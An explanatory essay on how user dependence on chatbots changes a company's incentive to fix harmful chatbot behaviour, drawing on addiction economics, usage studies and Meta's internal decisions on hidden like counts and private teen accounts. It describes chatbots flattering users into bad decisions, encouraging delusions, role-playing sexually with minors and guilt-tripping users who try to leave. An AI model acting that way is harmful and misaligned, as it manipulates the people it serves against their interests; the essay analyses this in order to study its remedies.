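# How User Dependence Changes a Company's Incentive to Fix Harmful AI Behavior

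## What user dependence is and how a chatbot's maker decides on a fix

User dependence is a state in which a person finds it hard or distressing to stop using a product, even when using it harms them. Researchers have long studied it in gambling, and later in video games and social media. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, they have also looked for it among people who talk to AI systems. These systems include general assistants such as ChatGPT and companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI, whose appeal is mainly friendship, romance or emotional support.

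A company that finds its chatbot flattering people into bad decisions, or drawing them away from their friends, has to decide whether to change it and by how much. Dependent users complicate that decision because they may be both the people the behavior harms most and the ones who protest loudest when it is removed. What they depend on strongly affects whether they push the company toward a fix or away from one.

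### Habit, reliance, dependence, addiction and lock-in

Engagement is measured use, such as time spent, messages sent or days active. By this measure, three different users all look like excellent customers: a programmer who keeps a chatbot open all day, a lonely man who talks to a companion chatbot until three in the morning and has twice deleted and reinstalled the app, and a firm that keeps years of client records and templates inside one AI product.

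When a problem comes up, the programmer opens the chat window out of habit, without deciding to. She also relies on the chatbot, because she plans her week on the assumption that it will write her tests. But she is not dependent on it, since if the service vanished for a fortnight she would be slower and annoyed but would get on with her work. The lonely man is dependent, because stopping distresses him and he has tried to stop and failed. The firm is locked in. It would lose data, money and staff time by moving to a rival (its switching costs), so it stays with a product it might otherwise leave, whatever its staff feel about it.

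Clinical addiction is narrower than dependence because a diagnosis requires meeting set thresholds. The nearest recognized condition is gaming disorder. According to *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the World Health Organization's disease classification defines it by impaired control, growing priority over other activities and continuation despite bad consequences, typically over twelve months. The American psychiatric manual lists nine criteria for internet gaming disorder, and a diagnosis requires five of them within a year. Chatbot addiction has no agreed definition, and some critics doubt that the concept is sound because they see too little evidence of real impairment. The lonely man is dependent whether or not he would qualify as addicted.

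One experiment comes close to testing dependence among people who use AI for work, such as programmers. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 American ChatGPT users, 84.4% of whom used it most often for productivity, and blocked their access to more than thirty AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group showed no significant change in emotional state or time spent working, and their loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation. These results do not look like withdrawal, but they suggest that ordinary use had somewhat reduced people's social contact, so a product can do harm without dependence. However, participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and a person who cannot stop is unlikely to sign up for that.

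Hours of use are also a poor guide to dependence. In the same experiment, daily time with AI did not predict how much a person's loneliness changed, but the age of their account did. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults see AI dependence, found that their descriptions of their own behavior fit poorly with time-based measures of dependence.

### Depending on the product and depending on the behavior

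A person can depend on the product itself, including the account, the stored memory of past conversations and the routine of opening it at night. They can also depend on the behavior that does the harm, such as flattery, romance or constant availability. If the company removes the flattery and leaves everything else in place, a person who depends on the product still has what they need and will probably complain but stay, while one who depends on the flattery has a reason to look for it elsewhere.

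In one of the Reddit accounts that Shen and colleagues collected, a user frustrated by Character.AI's content filter looked for chatbots without filters, found Spicy Chat, and developed a compulsive sexual habit there. Another user had repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account and chats and still could not stop. Among people who had tried to cut down or quit, 13 called it helpful and 15 did not. Among those hooked on fictional role-play, 18 of 19 reports of taking up a hobby or a substitute, such as writing stories or role-playing without a chatbot, were favorable. The samples are tiny and self-selected, but these results are what one would expect if many of these people wanted the experience more than the app.

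The firm with its client records depends only on the product. For the lonely man, dependence on the product is harder to separate from dependence on the chatbot's behavior. Character.AI warned departing users on its account-deletion screen, which the same study reproduces, that they would lose their characters, their chats and "the love that we shared". The chats are stored data and the love is a matter of behavior, but each supports the other, since a rival can copy a companion's warmth much more easily than it can copy two years of shared history. The distinction is therefore often one of degree, but it still matters because most fixes change the behavior and leave the account unchanged.

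### What counts as harmful behavior, and the kinds of fix

Harmful behavior here means a recurring pattern in a model's replies that leaves users, or people around them, worse off. The standard example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Other examples include encouraging delusions or self-harm, engaging in sexual role-play with minors, and making a user feel guilty for leaving. A single factual error, a high price, or a data leak does not count. Character.AI's deletion screen is a borderline case because it is presumably fixed text that an employee wrote. Still, a company deciding whether to reword it faces much the same choice.

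A fix is any change meant to reduce a harmful behavior. A company can retrain the model, which changes the model itself and so affects every conversation, sometimes with unintended side effects. A faster option is to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before each conversation. The company can also add a filter, a separate program that detects certain exchanges and blocks them or passes them to a more cautious model. It can change a default setting and let users change it back, or limit use through break reminders, daily caps or age restrictions. It can also withdraw a feature or a whole model.

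These fixes affect a dependent user very differently. A new default still lets the user return to the old behavior, and a reminder does not change the behavior at all. Withdrawing the model removes the harm along with everything else the user valued, and it is the only one of these fixes that someone attached to that model cannot ignore.

### Ratings, tests and income

A chatbot starts as a language model, a network trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. The maker then shows raters pairs of answers to the same request and asks which they prefer. It uses these choices to train a second network, called a reward model, to give any answer a score r. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean even odds, and if A scores one point higher, the rater picks it about 73% of the time.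 The maker then adjusts the chatbot over many rounds so that its answers score higher.

Besides ratings, makers use tasks with checkable answers and judgments produced by other models to train chatbots, and some collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ordinary users. A rater generally judges an answer shortly after reading it, so the score doesn't reflect harm that builds up over months of conversation unless someone deliberately accounts for it.

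Before releasing a change widely, a company can run an A/B test, an experiment that gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product and compares what they do. To test a less flattering version of its chatbot, for example, it might give that version to 5% of users, keep the rest on the old one, and after four weeks compare messages sent and retention, the share of users who are still using the product. Because users were assigned at random, a difference too large to be explained by chance must come from the change. The company logs messages and cancellations automatically, but it has to ask users about loneliness. Managers may therefore have to weigh a precise estimate of lost use against a vague estimate of harm avoided.

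How much lost use matters depends on how the maker earns its money.

- **Subscriptions** bring in a flat fee. An extra hour of chat costs computing power and earns nothing directly, so what counts is whether the user renews.
- **Advertising** income grows with the time people spend and the number of ads they see.
- **In-app purchases**, such as extra messages or a companion's new voice, earn most from whoever buys most often.
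- **Business customers** pay per employee or by the amount of use, and the manager who signs the contract is often not the person who talks to the chatbot.

The programmer may fall under the last of these, and the lonely man under any of the first three. A company with several sources of income can therefore have reasons both for and against the same fix.

### How common dependence is

The best-known controlled study is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and so has a stake in the results. The trial asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. It randomly assigned each person to one of three forms (text, a neutral voice, or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal, or anything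 the person liked). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, problematic use and emotional dependence, meaning distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

Most participants were far from dependent. After the first week, the average dependence score was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. Average use was 5.32 minutes a day, barely above the required minimum, although the heaviest user averaged nearly 28. People who spent more time each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent. The researchers assigned the form and topic of the conversations, but participants chose how long to talk. The finding therefore does not establish that longer use caused these outcomes, since lonely people may talk to the chatbot more.

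The effect of the voices is somewhat hard to interpret. At equal daily use, people with either voice scored lower on dependence than people with text. But they also used the chatbot more, for 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 5.56 with the neutral one, compared with 4.35 with text. Comparing people at equal minutes leaves out the effect of the extra use the voices caused, so the voices' total effect could be a smaller reduction in dependence, or even an increase. Fang and colleagues created the two voice personalities using only different system prompts, which suggests that a maker can change a chatbot's manner with little effort.

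Unexpectedly, people assigned personal topics scored lower on dependence than people free to talk about anything. Among those assigned non-personal topics, dependence rose more steeply with time spent than it did in the free-choice group. The researchers wonder whether heavy users of practical advice come to rely on the chatbot for decisions, though they did not test this. If they are right, the programmer is at greater risk of dependence than she appears to be.

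The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so a drop in average loneliness over the month could be due to the season. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) was designed to address that gap by comparing people assigned to Replika with a group assigned an activity without AI.

Surveys show more about how people use AI than about whether they depend on it. In November 2026 the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published a study of people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. It surveyed 15,925 people between late May and late August (Fingerlakes1.com, *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate*, 2026). Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reported that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had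 used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers said they could not tell which led to which. In 14 of the countries the researchers used non-random online samples, so the percentages may not hold for young people in general.

Having used a companion is very different from being unable to stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment. That is roughly one two-hundredth of Gallup's companion figure, but the two figures measure different things in different populations, and neither is a rate of dependence as defined here.

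The typology by Shen and colleagues cannot supply a rate either, because it starts from people who already described their own use as addictive. What it offers is detail. The researchers analyzed 334 Reddit posts and comments and sorted those they could into three types:

| Type | Entries | What holds the user | Design feature that users blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escapist Roleplay | 125 | Immersion in invented worlds and characters | Customization, many parallel chats |
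| Pseudosocial Companion | 86 | Attachment to the chatbot as friend or partner | Agreeableness, humanlike emotional appeals |
| Epistemic Rabbit Hole | 13 | Endless questions and answers | Instant replies |

Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described the chatbot dominating the person's thoughts, 32% a conflict with work or other duties, and 19% bad feelings when the person could not use it. The researchers found that users opened more threads and brought the chatbot more kinds of problems, but did not find classic tolerance, in which a person needs more and more time to get the same effect. Role-play was the largest group, although earlier research had concentrated on companionship.

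All these studies rely on self-reports. Dependent people may not notice their dependence or may be ashamed of it, and people who post about addiction on Reddit are not typical users. Two weeks after Zhao and colleagues' experiment ended, participants who had given up AI for the longer period reported using it much less than the control group did, but the ChatGPT logs that 326 participants agreed to share showed no significant difference. The logs covered only one product and some of the participants, so the reports may still have been honest. A maker's own logs record how long people use the product, but not whether users are distressed.

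Many users also say that chatbots help them. Gault reports that almost half of the young Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship as high in quality, though only 12% of those in Poland did, and in most countries a middling rating was the most common. Fang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which even short-term use reduced loneliness. One Reddit user credited a "comfort bot" with helping them work through trauma and seek medical care. Shen and colleagues quote that account as an example of how dependence on a chatbot forms, and it may well accurately describe both the help and the dependence.

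## How dependent users change the costs and benefits of a fix

Even when a chatbot both helps and harms someone, its maker still has to decide whether a fix is worth the money. Suppose, for the moment, that it cares only about profit. It then makes a fix when

L + R + D > U + C

where each letter stands for an amount of money over the same period, say a year.

- L is the legal loss that the fix averts: the chance of a court award, settlement or fine, multiplied by its size. Only the part of the risk that the fix removes counts. If people can sue over last year's conversations whatever the company does now, that risk stays out of the sum.
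- R is the reputational loss averted, such as newcomers who would have stayed away after a bad news story.
- D is the retention loss averted, meaning income from existing users who would leave because the product harms them.
- U is the income lost because people use the product less after the fix, or quit over it.
- C is the cost of the work, including engineers' time, testing and the computing power to run a filter.

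Harm to users has no term of its own. It matters to this company only if users leave, sue or put other people off.

Dependence mainly affects D and U. Dependent users are less likely to leave when a product harms them, so D shrinks and the company loses less by doing nothing. When the harmful behavior is itself what keeps people using the product, removing it costs the company more, so U grows. A company can face one effect without the other. For example, a firm that keeps its client records inside an AI product will tolerate a lot before leaving, but it wouldn't use the product any less if the product stopped flattering its users.

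### A worked example

The figures here are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. A chatbot has 10 million users. Five percent of them, or 500,000 people, are dependent and bring in $200 each per year, or $100 million in total. The other 9.5 million bring in $20 each, or $190 million in total. Dependent users therefore supply about a third of the company's $290 million in annual revenue.

A fix would cut income from the dependent users by 30% ($30 million) and from everyone else by 2% ($3.8 million), so U is $33.8 million. For now, this leaves out the cost of making the fix, legal costs and effects on the company's reputation. If doing nothing would drive away 15% of revenue, D is $43.5 million, which is more than U, so the fix pays for itself. If dependence lowers that loss to 3%, D is $8.7 million and the fix costs the company $25.1 million a year more than it saves.

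A drop in the loss rate from 15% to 3% is large for so small a group to cause. If every dependent user stayed and the others still left at the old rate, the company would lose 15% of $190 million, or $28.5 million. D drops to $8.7 million only if the harm mostly affected heavy users, so that they made up most of the people who would have left. But on these numbers, keeping the dependent users, who are one in twenty, is enough to bring D below $33.8 million.

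The threat of a lawsuit could offset the $33.8 million cost of the fix if the potential award were large enough. If the company faces a 5% chance each year of a court award, and the fix would remove that chance entirely, the award would have to exceed $676 million to cover the cost by itself. If the fix only lowered the chance from 5% to 1%, the award would have to exceed $845 million. The Los Angeles jury that found Meta and Google negligent in March 2026 awarded $6 million, according to *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), though thousands of similar suits were pending. One award of that size a year would hardly matter to this company, but six would cover the cost of the fix.

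### Users who would put up with the fix as well

So far the dependent users have been attached to the behavior. If they are attached only to the product (the stored chats, the nightly routine), they tolerate the fix for much the same reason that they tolerate the harm. Say that it then costs 2% of everyone's income, or $5.8 million. Putting the two possibilities for D beside the two for U gives four cases:

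| Heavy users | Lost by doing nothing | Lost by the fix | Net result of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to leave, indifferent to the behavior | $43.5 million | $5.8 million | +$37.7 million |
| Free to leave, drawn by the behavior | $43.5 million | $33.8 million | +$9.7 million |
| Dependent on the product only | $8.7 million | $5.8 million | +$2.9 million |
| Dependent on the behavior | $8.7 million | $33.8 million | −$25.1 million |

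When users depend only on the product, the company still gains from the fix, but so little that the cost of the work could cancel the gain. With so little money at stake, a modest fine or a conscientious manager could be enough to get the fix made.

In practice, some dependent users are attached to the behavior itself and others are not. In this example, each tenth of them who are attached to it adds $2.8 million to the cost of the fix, so the fix loses money once slightly more than a tenth are. A company would therefore want to know what its heaviest users are attached to, which it can't learn from their hours of use.

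### Quality for the user who might leave

In a 1975 paper on monopoly and product quality, the economist Michael Spence gave a general reason why companies neglect customers they are in no danger of losing. When a monopoly that charges everyone the same price improves its product, it can raise the price only by as much as the marginal user, who is barely willing to buy, will pay for the improvement. That increase doesn't reflect how much everyone else values the improvement.

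Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare derive the result in a few lines. Give each user a type θ, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let v(s; θ) be what that user would pay for a product of quality s. Higher types will pay more. To sell to a fraction q of users, the company has to set its price at v(s; 1 − q), which is all that its least keen buyer will pay. If each unit costs c(s) to supply, its profit is

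q × [v(s; 1 − q) − c(s)]

and it raises quality until the marginal user's gain from a little more equals the extra cost per unit. A planner who wanted the greatest total benefit would use the average gain across all buyers instead.

Suppose a fix costs $1 per user and is worth $3 to the average user but only 50 cents to the marginal one. The company can raise the price by only 50 cents, so it would lose 50 cents on every user. It therefore doesn't make the fix, even though the fix is worth an average of $2 more per user than it costs. If the marginal user instead cares about quality more than the average user does, the monopoly supplies too much of it.

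The lonely man who talks to his AI companion until three in the morning is unlikely to leave because of the harm. He has already tried to leave and come back. But a fix may well drive him away, because he might switch to another app within a week if his companion became colder. The same person can therefore count for almost nothing in D and a great deal in U. Spence's result explains only part of this asymmetry, namely why a company ignores users who stay. The rest comes from what these users are attached to.

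*Who Pays for Switching Costs?*, by Arie and Grieco, says that economists since Paul Klemperer's 1987 work have weighed a supplier's short-term incentive to "harvest" loyal customers against its long-term incentive to "invest" in attracting new ones, whom it can harvest later. If moving to a rival would cost a customer $50 in lost data and effort, the supplier can charge up to $50 more than the rival before that customer leaves or, by the same reasoning, let the product get up to $50 worse. Suppliers know they can profit from this later, so they compete harder to sign customers up. Joseph Farrell and Klemperer concluded in 2007 that in most models the harvesting incentive is stronger and prices rise.

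Applied to harmful behavior, this suggests that a company still gaining users quickly has more reason to make a fix than one that relies on its existing users. New users have no stored chats to lose, and a scandal can put them off. The worked example leaves them out, so it probably understates how much a young company would lose by not making the fix.

### Addiction as a plan, and as a plan that fails

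Switching costs can explain why people stay with a harmful product, but not why they would object when the company removes the harm. Two economic theories of addiction explain such objections differently.

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, treat the addict as someone carrying out a consistent plan. A person's well-being at any moment depends on how much they consume now, c, and on a stock of past consumption, S. In the basic version the stock changes at the rate

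c − δS

so it rises with each use and fades at a rate δ. A person is potentially addicted to something if consuming more of it now leads them to consume more later. The addiction is harmful if the stock lowers their future well-being or earnings and beneficial if it raises them, as Becker and Murphy think religion and jogging can.

The rational addict knows all this and adds the future harm to the price. If a night of chatting is free but will leave the lonely man with tiredness and neglected friends, a harm he values at $15, he chats only when the night is worth more than $15 to him. On this view, a fix takes away something he had judged worthwhile, and his complaint is correct. Becker and Murphy accept that many addicts are miserable, but they argue that unhappiness often causes the addiction and that addicts would be even unhappier if someone stopped them consuming.

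The theory also predicts that a lasting change in price has a small effect at first and a larger one later, because the stock of past consumption takes time to adjust. For a user who valued the old behavior, a fix is much like a price rise, so a four-week A/B test would underestimate how much use the company would lose. The test would also underestimate how many people the harmful behavior would drive away, so the error doesn't clearly favor either fixing the behavior or leaving it alone. Becker and Murphy also expect strong addictions to end abruptly, so the heaviest users might show little sign of leaving before they quit.

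As evidence that addicts look ahead, "A Theory of Rational Addiction" cites an estimate that cigarette consumption per person had fallen by 34% eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health. Such a large fall would be unlikely if smokers ignored the future, although some of it must come from people who never started.

Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001), keep most of this structure but change how people weigh time. Their addict values the present and future as

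U(now) + β × [δU(next period) + δ²U(the period after) + …]

where δ is now the ordinary discount for delay, and β, a number below 1, marks down everything that isn't happening immediately. Take β = 0.7 and ignore δ. A late night with the chatbot gives the lonely man pleasure worth 10 and costs him 12 the next day. On Monday, when he thinks about Friday, both are in the future, so he compares 7 with 8.4 and decides to go to bed early. On Friday night the pleasure is immediate, so he compares 10 with 8.4 and opens the app. On Monday he would have welcomed a fix that took effect before the weekend. On Friday he is angry about it, and Friday is when the company measures his use.

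Gruber and Köszegi found that smoking fell after American states had passed a cigarette tax increase but before it took effect, which shows that smokers look ahead. Both theories predict this, so the data could not distinguish between them. Their evidence for β comes instead from psychological experiments about choice over time and from two patterns in smokers' behavior. Many smokers use self-control devices, such as betting with friends that they will stop, which a consistent planner would generally have no reason to do. Young smokers also predict their own behavior badly: 56% of high school seniors who smoked said that they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31% of them had quit by then. Many smokers also try to quit and fail. Of 46 million American smokers in 1993, 38 million had tried to stop at some point, and 54% of serious attempts failed within a week. These failures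 are weaker evidence because consistent planners might also fail while they learn how hard quitting is, though Gruber and Köszegi find it implausible that people learn so slowly.

The best cigarette tax depends on which theory is right. If smokers plan consistently, the tax needs to cover only the harm they do to others. If they don't, it should also reflect the harm they do to themselves, which Gruber and Köszegi put at around $30 a pack. This raises the best tax by at least a dollar a pack.

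A user who knows he has trouble with self-control might pay for help, which would give the company a reason to sell him the fix. Gruber and Köszegi doubt that this would work well, because if one firm sold an injection that made smoking painful, another would have an incentive to sell a drug that relieved the pain. Similarly, someone who pays to have a companion app close at midnight can then open a different one.

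### The "Digital Addiction" experiment

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested directly for habit and self-control problems in people's phone use. Between March and July 2020, they had about 2,000 American adults install an app that recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The 1,933 people in the final analysis initially averaged 153 minutes a day on these apps.

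To measure habit, the researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. During that time, this group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a drop of 39%. Their use was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that.

To measure self-control problems, the researchers gave a separately randomized 60% of participants a tool for setting a daily time limit on each app. A new limit took effect only the next day, so people had to choose it before they were tempted. Nobody paid them to use the tool, but 89% set a limit that would have restricted their use at some point, and 78% still had one in the last weeks of the study. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, they were willing to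 give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. Someone who always follows their own plan, like the addict in Becker and Murphy's model, has no reason to pay for a limit on their own use.

Allcott and colleagues used these results to estimate how much use comes from self-control problems. The payments let them measure how use changes with price. The limits cut use by about 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks, as much as a charge of $1.09 an hour would have, so temptation had been raising use as much as a subsidy of that size would. Habit adds to this effect over time. In their model, an extra minute of use a day in one three-week period leads to about a third of a minute more a day in the next, and in the long run the 24 minutes become 48, or 31% of average use.

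There are reasons to be cautious about the 31% estimate. The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and the researchers helped them set limits that matched the screen time they said they wanted. Allcott and colleagues also point out that if habits fade when people use the apps less, the effect of the limits should have grown over the twelve weeks, but it shrank slightly. However, most of their alternative calculations gave larger estimates, as did weighting the sample to better match the American population.

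Even the 16% cut would be expensive for a company whose income depends on screen time. The loss would also be very uneven across users, since self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for roughly a quarter of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. This matches the assumption in the worked example that a fix loses little revenue from most users and a lot from a few. However, lost minutes may not translate directly into lost revenue, and chatbots differ from news feeds.

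### Whether dependent users really stay

It seems almost true by definition that dependent users are less likely to leave, since they find it hard to stop. Theory supports this too. *Procrastination markets* (2021) models consumers who put things off and shows that they often fail to switch to a better offer after signing up, so they put little downward pressure on the prices they pay. Regulators in Britain, Canada and Australia have recognized the same problem in real markets.

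Evidence from smoking complicates the claim that dependence reduces the retention loss from leaving a harm unfixed. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (Chaloupka, 1990) found that more addicted smokers responded more to price changes in the long run than less addicted smokers, as Becker and Murphy's theory implies. If chatbot users are similar, dependence delays the retention loss more than it prevents it, and a company that looks only at this year's figures will underestimate the cost of inaction.

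The comparison with smoking has limits. A smoker sees the price every time he buys a packet, while someone who has drifted away from friends over two years may never connect the change with the chatbot. Smokers can also respond to the price by smoking less without quitting. The claim probably holds over a year or two for harm that users don't notice, but it is much weaker over a longer period for harm that they can see.

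### Whether the harm is what drives use

The phone experiment does not show which app features caused the excess use. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues distinguish merely engaging features from addictive ones, which people would choose in advance to be without if they could. Both kinds increase time spent, so a company that looks only at engagement can't tell them apart.

The programmer will use a chatbot more if it remembers the details of her project, and she would choose that feature in advance. A goodbye message that makes the lonely man feel guilty may also keep him chatting longer in the evening, but in a calm moment he would probably switch it off. Only the guilt-inducing message needs a fix. *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) models competing social media platforms. It assumes that harmful content raises engagement, and finds that platforms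 amplify less of it when fewer users overlook what it does to them.

Lost use can also overstate lost income. The worked example treats the two as equal when it applies a 30% cut, which is roughly right for advertising and pay-per-message companions but not for flat subscriptions. A subscriber who chats for an hour less each night may even be more likely to renew. Participants who had the time-limit tool became more likely to think that their phones made their lives better, while those who were paid to cut down did not. So U is large when a fix would lead users to cancel or buy less, and an A/B test that counts messages may badly overstate it.

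### Heavy use as a sound choice

Some people use a product heavily because it is good for them, so a fix may take away something valuable. The phone experiment offers a fair amount of support for this view. At the start, 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount, and most thought their phones made their lives better. Cutting down brought modest gains, mainly in concentration, with no clear change in happiness, anxiety or depression. The 2026 brief estimates that overuse costs all American social media users together about $20 billion a year. It estimates that a single platform provides Americans with $50 billion to more than $300 billion in value a year, beyond what they pay for it.

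But people can use a product more than they want to even when it is worth having. The participants who set limits on themselves did not delete the apps. They wanted to keep most of the product and use one part of it less, which a well-aimed fix would try to let them do. The averages also give little information about the 13% with more than 100 excess minutes a day, who are closer to the dependent users this section is about.

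The objection doesn't change the company's calculation, because an hour of use brings in the same advertising money whether the user is glad of it or regrets it. It does affect how confident anyone should be that users gain when a fix reduces use. If Becker and Murphy are right about a given user, the lost use is something taken from him, but if Gruber and Köszegi are right, part of it is harm that the fix prevented. To find out, a company could ask users in advance which version they would choose for next month, then compare their answers with what they do when the month comes.

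### Companies that do not simply maximize profit

Managers are also influenced by their consciences, rivalries, staff who might resign and bosses who set targets, and not all of these favor a fix. A team whose bonus depends on daily active users may resist a fix even where users pay by subscription and spending fewer hours on the product wouldn't reduce profit. And a company that did want to maximize profit would have to guess at most of the costs and benefits, since it can measure lost use in weeks but may wait years to learn what a lawsuit costs.

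Screen-time tools are a small test of how companies behave. Most large platforms and phone makers offer them, but few people use them, partly because companies bury them in settings menus, as Allcott and colleagues observe. Most built-in tools, including Apple's Screen Time and Google's Digital Wellbeing, also let users override a limit at once. One would expect this from companies that want credit for a fix without losing any use. But Apple, whose tool is just as easy to override, earns most of its money from selling devices, not from time spent on social media. Companies may also have an innocent reason to allow overrides, since people may abandon a limit altogether if they can't relax it when they need to.

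The inequality is better read as a measure of pressure than as a forecast of what any one company will do. It still applies to a company with good intentions, because it shows how much acting on them would cost. Suppose the maker in the worked example would give up $10 million a year for its users' sake. If its heavy users depend only on the product, it makes the fix and probably comes out ahead. If they depend on the behavior, the fix costs a net $25.1 million, so even this company leaves the behavior in place.

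## What fixes cost social media companies in engagement

Social media companies have measured many of the losses for which the worked example used invented figures. The fullest record concerns Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta earns almost all its money from advertising, so losing use is nearly the same as losing income. Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked a large set of its internal documents in 2021, and lawsuits by school districts and American states have since made more public.

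This evidence varies in quality. An internal experiment with a margin of error is strong evidence about what it measured, while an employee's chat message shows only what that employee thought. Witnesses testify under oath, but usually for one side. Many of the documents became public as short quotations in Lieff Cabraser's *Plaintiffs’ Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief for school districts suing Meta and other platforms. The districts' lawyers chose the quotations, which a Meta spokesman called "cherry-picked" in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

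### Project Daisy and hidden like counts

Instagram shows how many people have liked each post. Some teenagers found this stressful, so in November 2019 Meta announced Project Daisy, a test in which people could see the number of likes on their own posts but not on anyone else's. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a draft paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center and Public Interest Tech Lab, reproduces the results from the documents Haugen leaked. Compared with a control group, Instagram users with hidden counts changed as follows:

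| Measure | Change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.0% | ±0.9 |
| Ads shown in the feed | −0.06% | ±0.19 |
| Ad clicks | −0.92% | ±0.30 |
| Time spent | −0.29% | ±0.24 |
| Likes | −1.16% | ±0.32 |
| Comments | −2.13% | ±0.70 |
| Daily users | −0.09% | ±0.07 |

The true revenue loss could be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.9%. The fall in ad clicks is much more certain and probably explains part of that loss. People saw about as many ads as before but clicked on fewer. Revenue also seems to have fallen by more than time spent did, so a test that measured only time spent would probably have understated the loss.

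Teenagers, the group Meta most wanted to protect, gave fewer likes, wrote fewer comments and followed fewer new accounts. However, the changes in their time on the app (−0.19%, ±0.49) and in how many of them opened it each day were too small to distinguish from zero.

The evidence that Daisy helped users is mixed. After seven weeks, Instagram surveyed about 5,500 younger users. Those with hidden like counts compared their likes with other people's less often (an average score of 2.44, against 2.64 in the control group) and cared slightly less about how many they got. They also found it harder to tell which posts were popular. But when Instagram asked how good they had felt while looking at their feed, the two groups gave almost identical answers, 3.51 and 3.52. Older users with hidden counts felt slightly worse after three weeks, but that difference had disappeared by week seven.

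Meta's staff disagreed about what to make of this. One employee, quoted by Lieff Cabraser, called Daisy a rare change that could improve well-being for almost everyone. The research team tentatively recommended launching it on Instagram, citing enthusiasm among policymakers, journalists and academics, but called the case for it "a judgment call". Meta has long maintained that the results were inconclusive. That is fair for the effect on how people felt, but the effect on comparing likes was fairly clear, though small.

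The researchers advised against launching Daisy on Facebook, where Meta had tested it only in Australia. The results for teenagers were similar, but older users cared little about likes, and teenagers made up only about 5% of Facebook's users. A benefit to such a small group barely changes the average for all users, and the same would be true of a benefit to dependent users.

Instagram planned to launch Daisy, which hid like counts, on March 3, 2020. The two options in a later document were to launch it after more research and adjustments or to block it for missing commercial targets, including revenue. Instagram released it in May 2021, 14 months late, as a setting that users had to turn on. It explained that some people had found hidden counts helpful and others annoying.

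That is a reasonable argument for giving users a choice, but it doesn't settle which option should be the default. According to internal figures in the school districts' brief, only 0.72% of users turned the setting on. If those users were typical, the revenue loss fell from 1% to less than 0.01%, and most of the benefit was lost too. Meta did not agree to hide like counts for teenagers by default until its 2026 settlement with the states.

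### Private accounts for teenagers

The decision about private accounts involved a more serious harm and a larger expected loss of engagement. Strangers could find teenagers on Instagram and send them messages, some sexual. In late 2019, Meta's researchers interviewed Instagram users in Los Angeles, and almost all thought young people's accounts should be private by default. The lead researcher recommended this for all teenagers.

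Meta asked its growth team, whose job was to increase the number of users, to estimate the effect of making accounts private by default. According to Lieff Cabraser's summary of documents and depositions, the team calculated in 2020 that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year. Another internal document estimated that the change would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in direct messages. By these estimates, Meta would have prevented about 1,300 unwanted interactions for every teenage user it lost. In April 2020, it decided to keep the existing default.

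The school districts allege that a year's delay allowed 1.9 billion unwanted interactions between adults and minors, which they calculate by multiplying 5.4 million a day by 365. But they first describe the 5.4 million as unwanted interactions in general, so some may have come from other teenagers.

In August 2020, Meta's policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended launching private accounts. Only the growth team objected, forecasting that the change would leave Instagram with 2.2% fewer daily teenage users in five years, and Meta again decided to wait.

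Meta's growth team was concerned that people with private accounts make fewer connections, see less activity and gradually use the app less. The forecast loss could therefore occur even if teenagers accepted the private setting. Eight in ten young people did accept it in internal tests, a Meta spokesman said, according to Anchorage Daily News' *As Meta chased younger users for Facebook and Instagram, employees raised safety*, which reprinted a 2023 Washington Post investigation. A companion chatbot's maker doesn't face this loss, because the chatbot's users don't need other users to find them.

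In 2021 Instagram compromised by preselecting "private" when new users under 16 chose between a public and a private account. Existing teenage users kept their settings. Instagram also said it would stop adults from messaging teenagers who didn't follow them, but in February 2022 an internal review found that half of the message requests to teenagers still came from adults.

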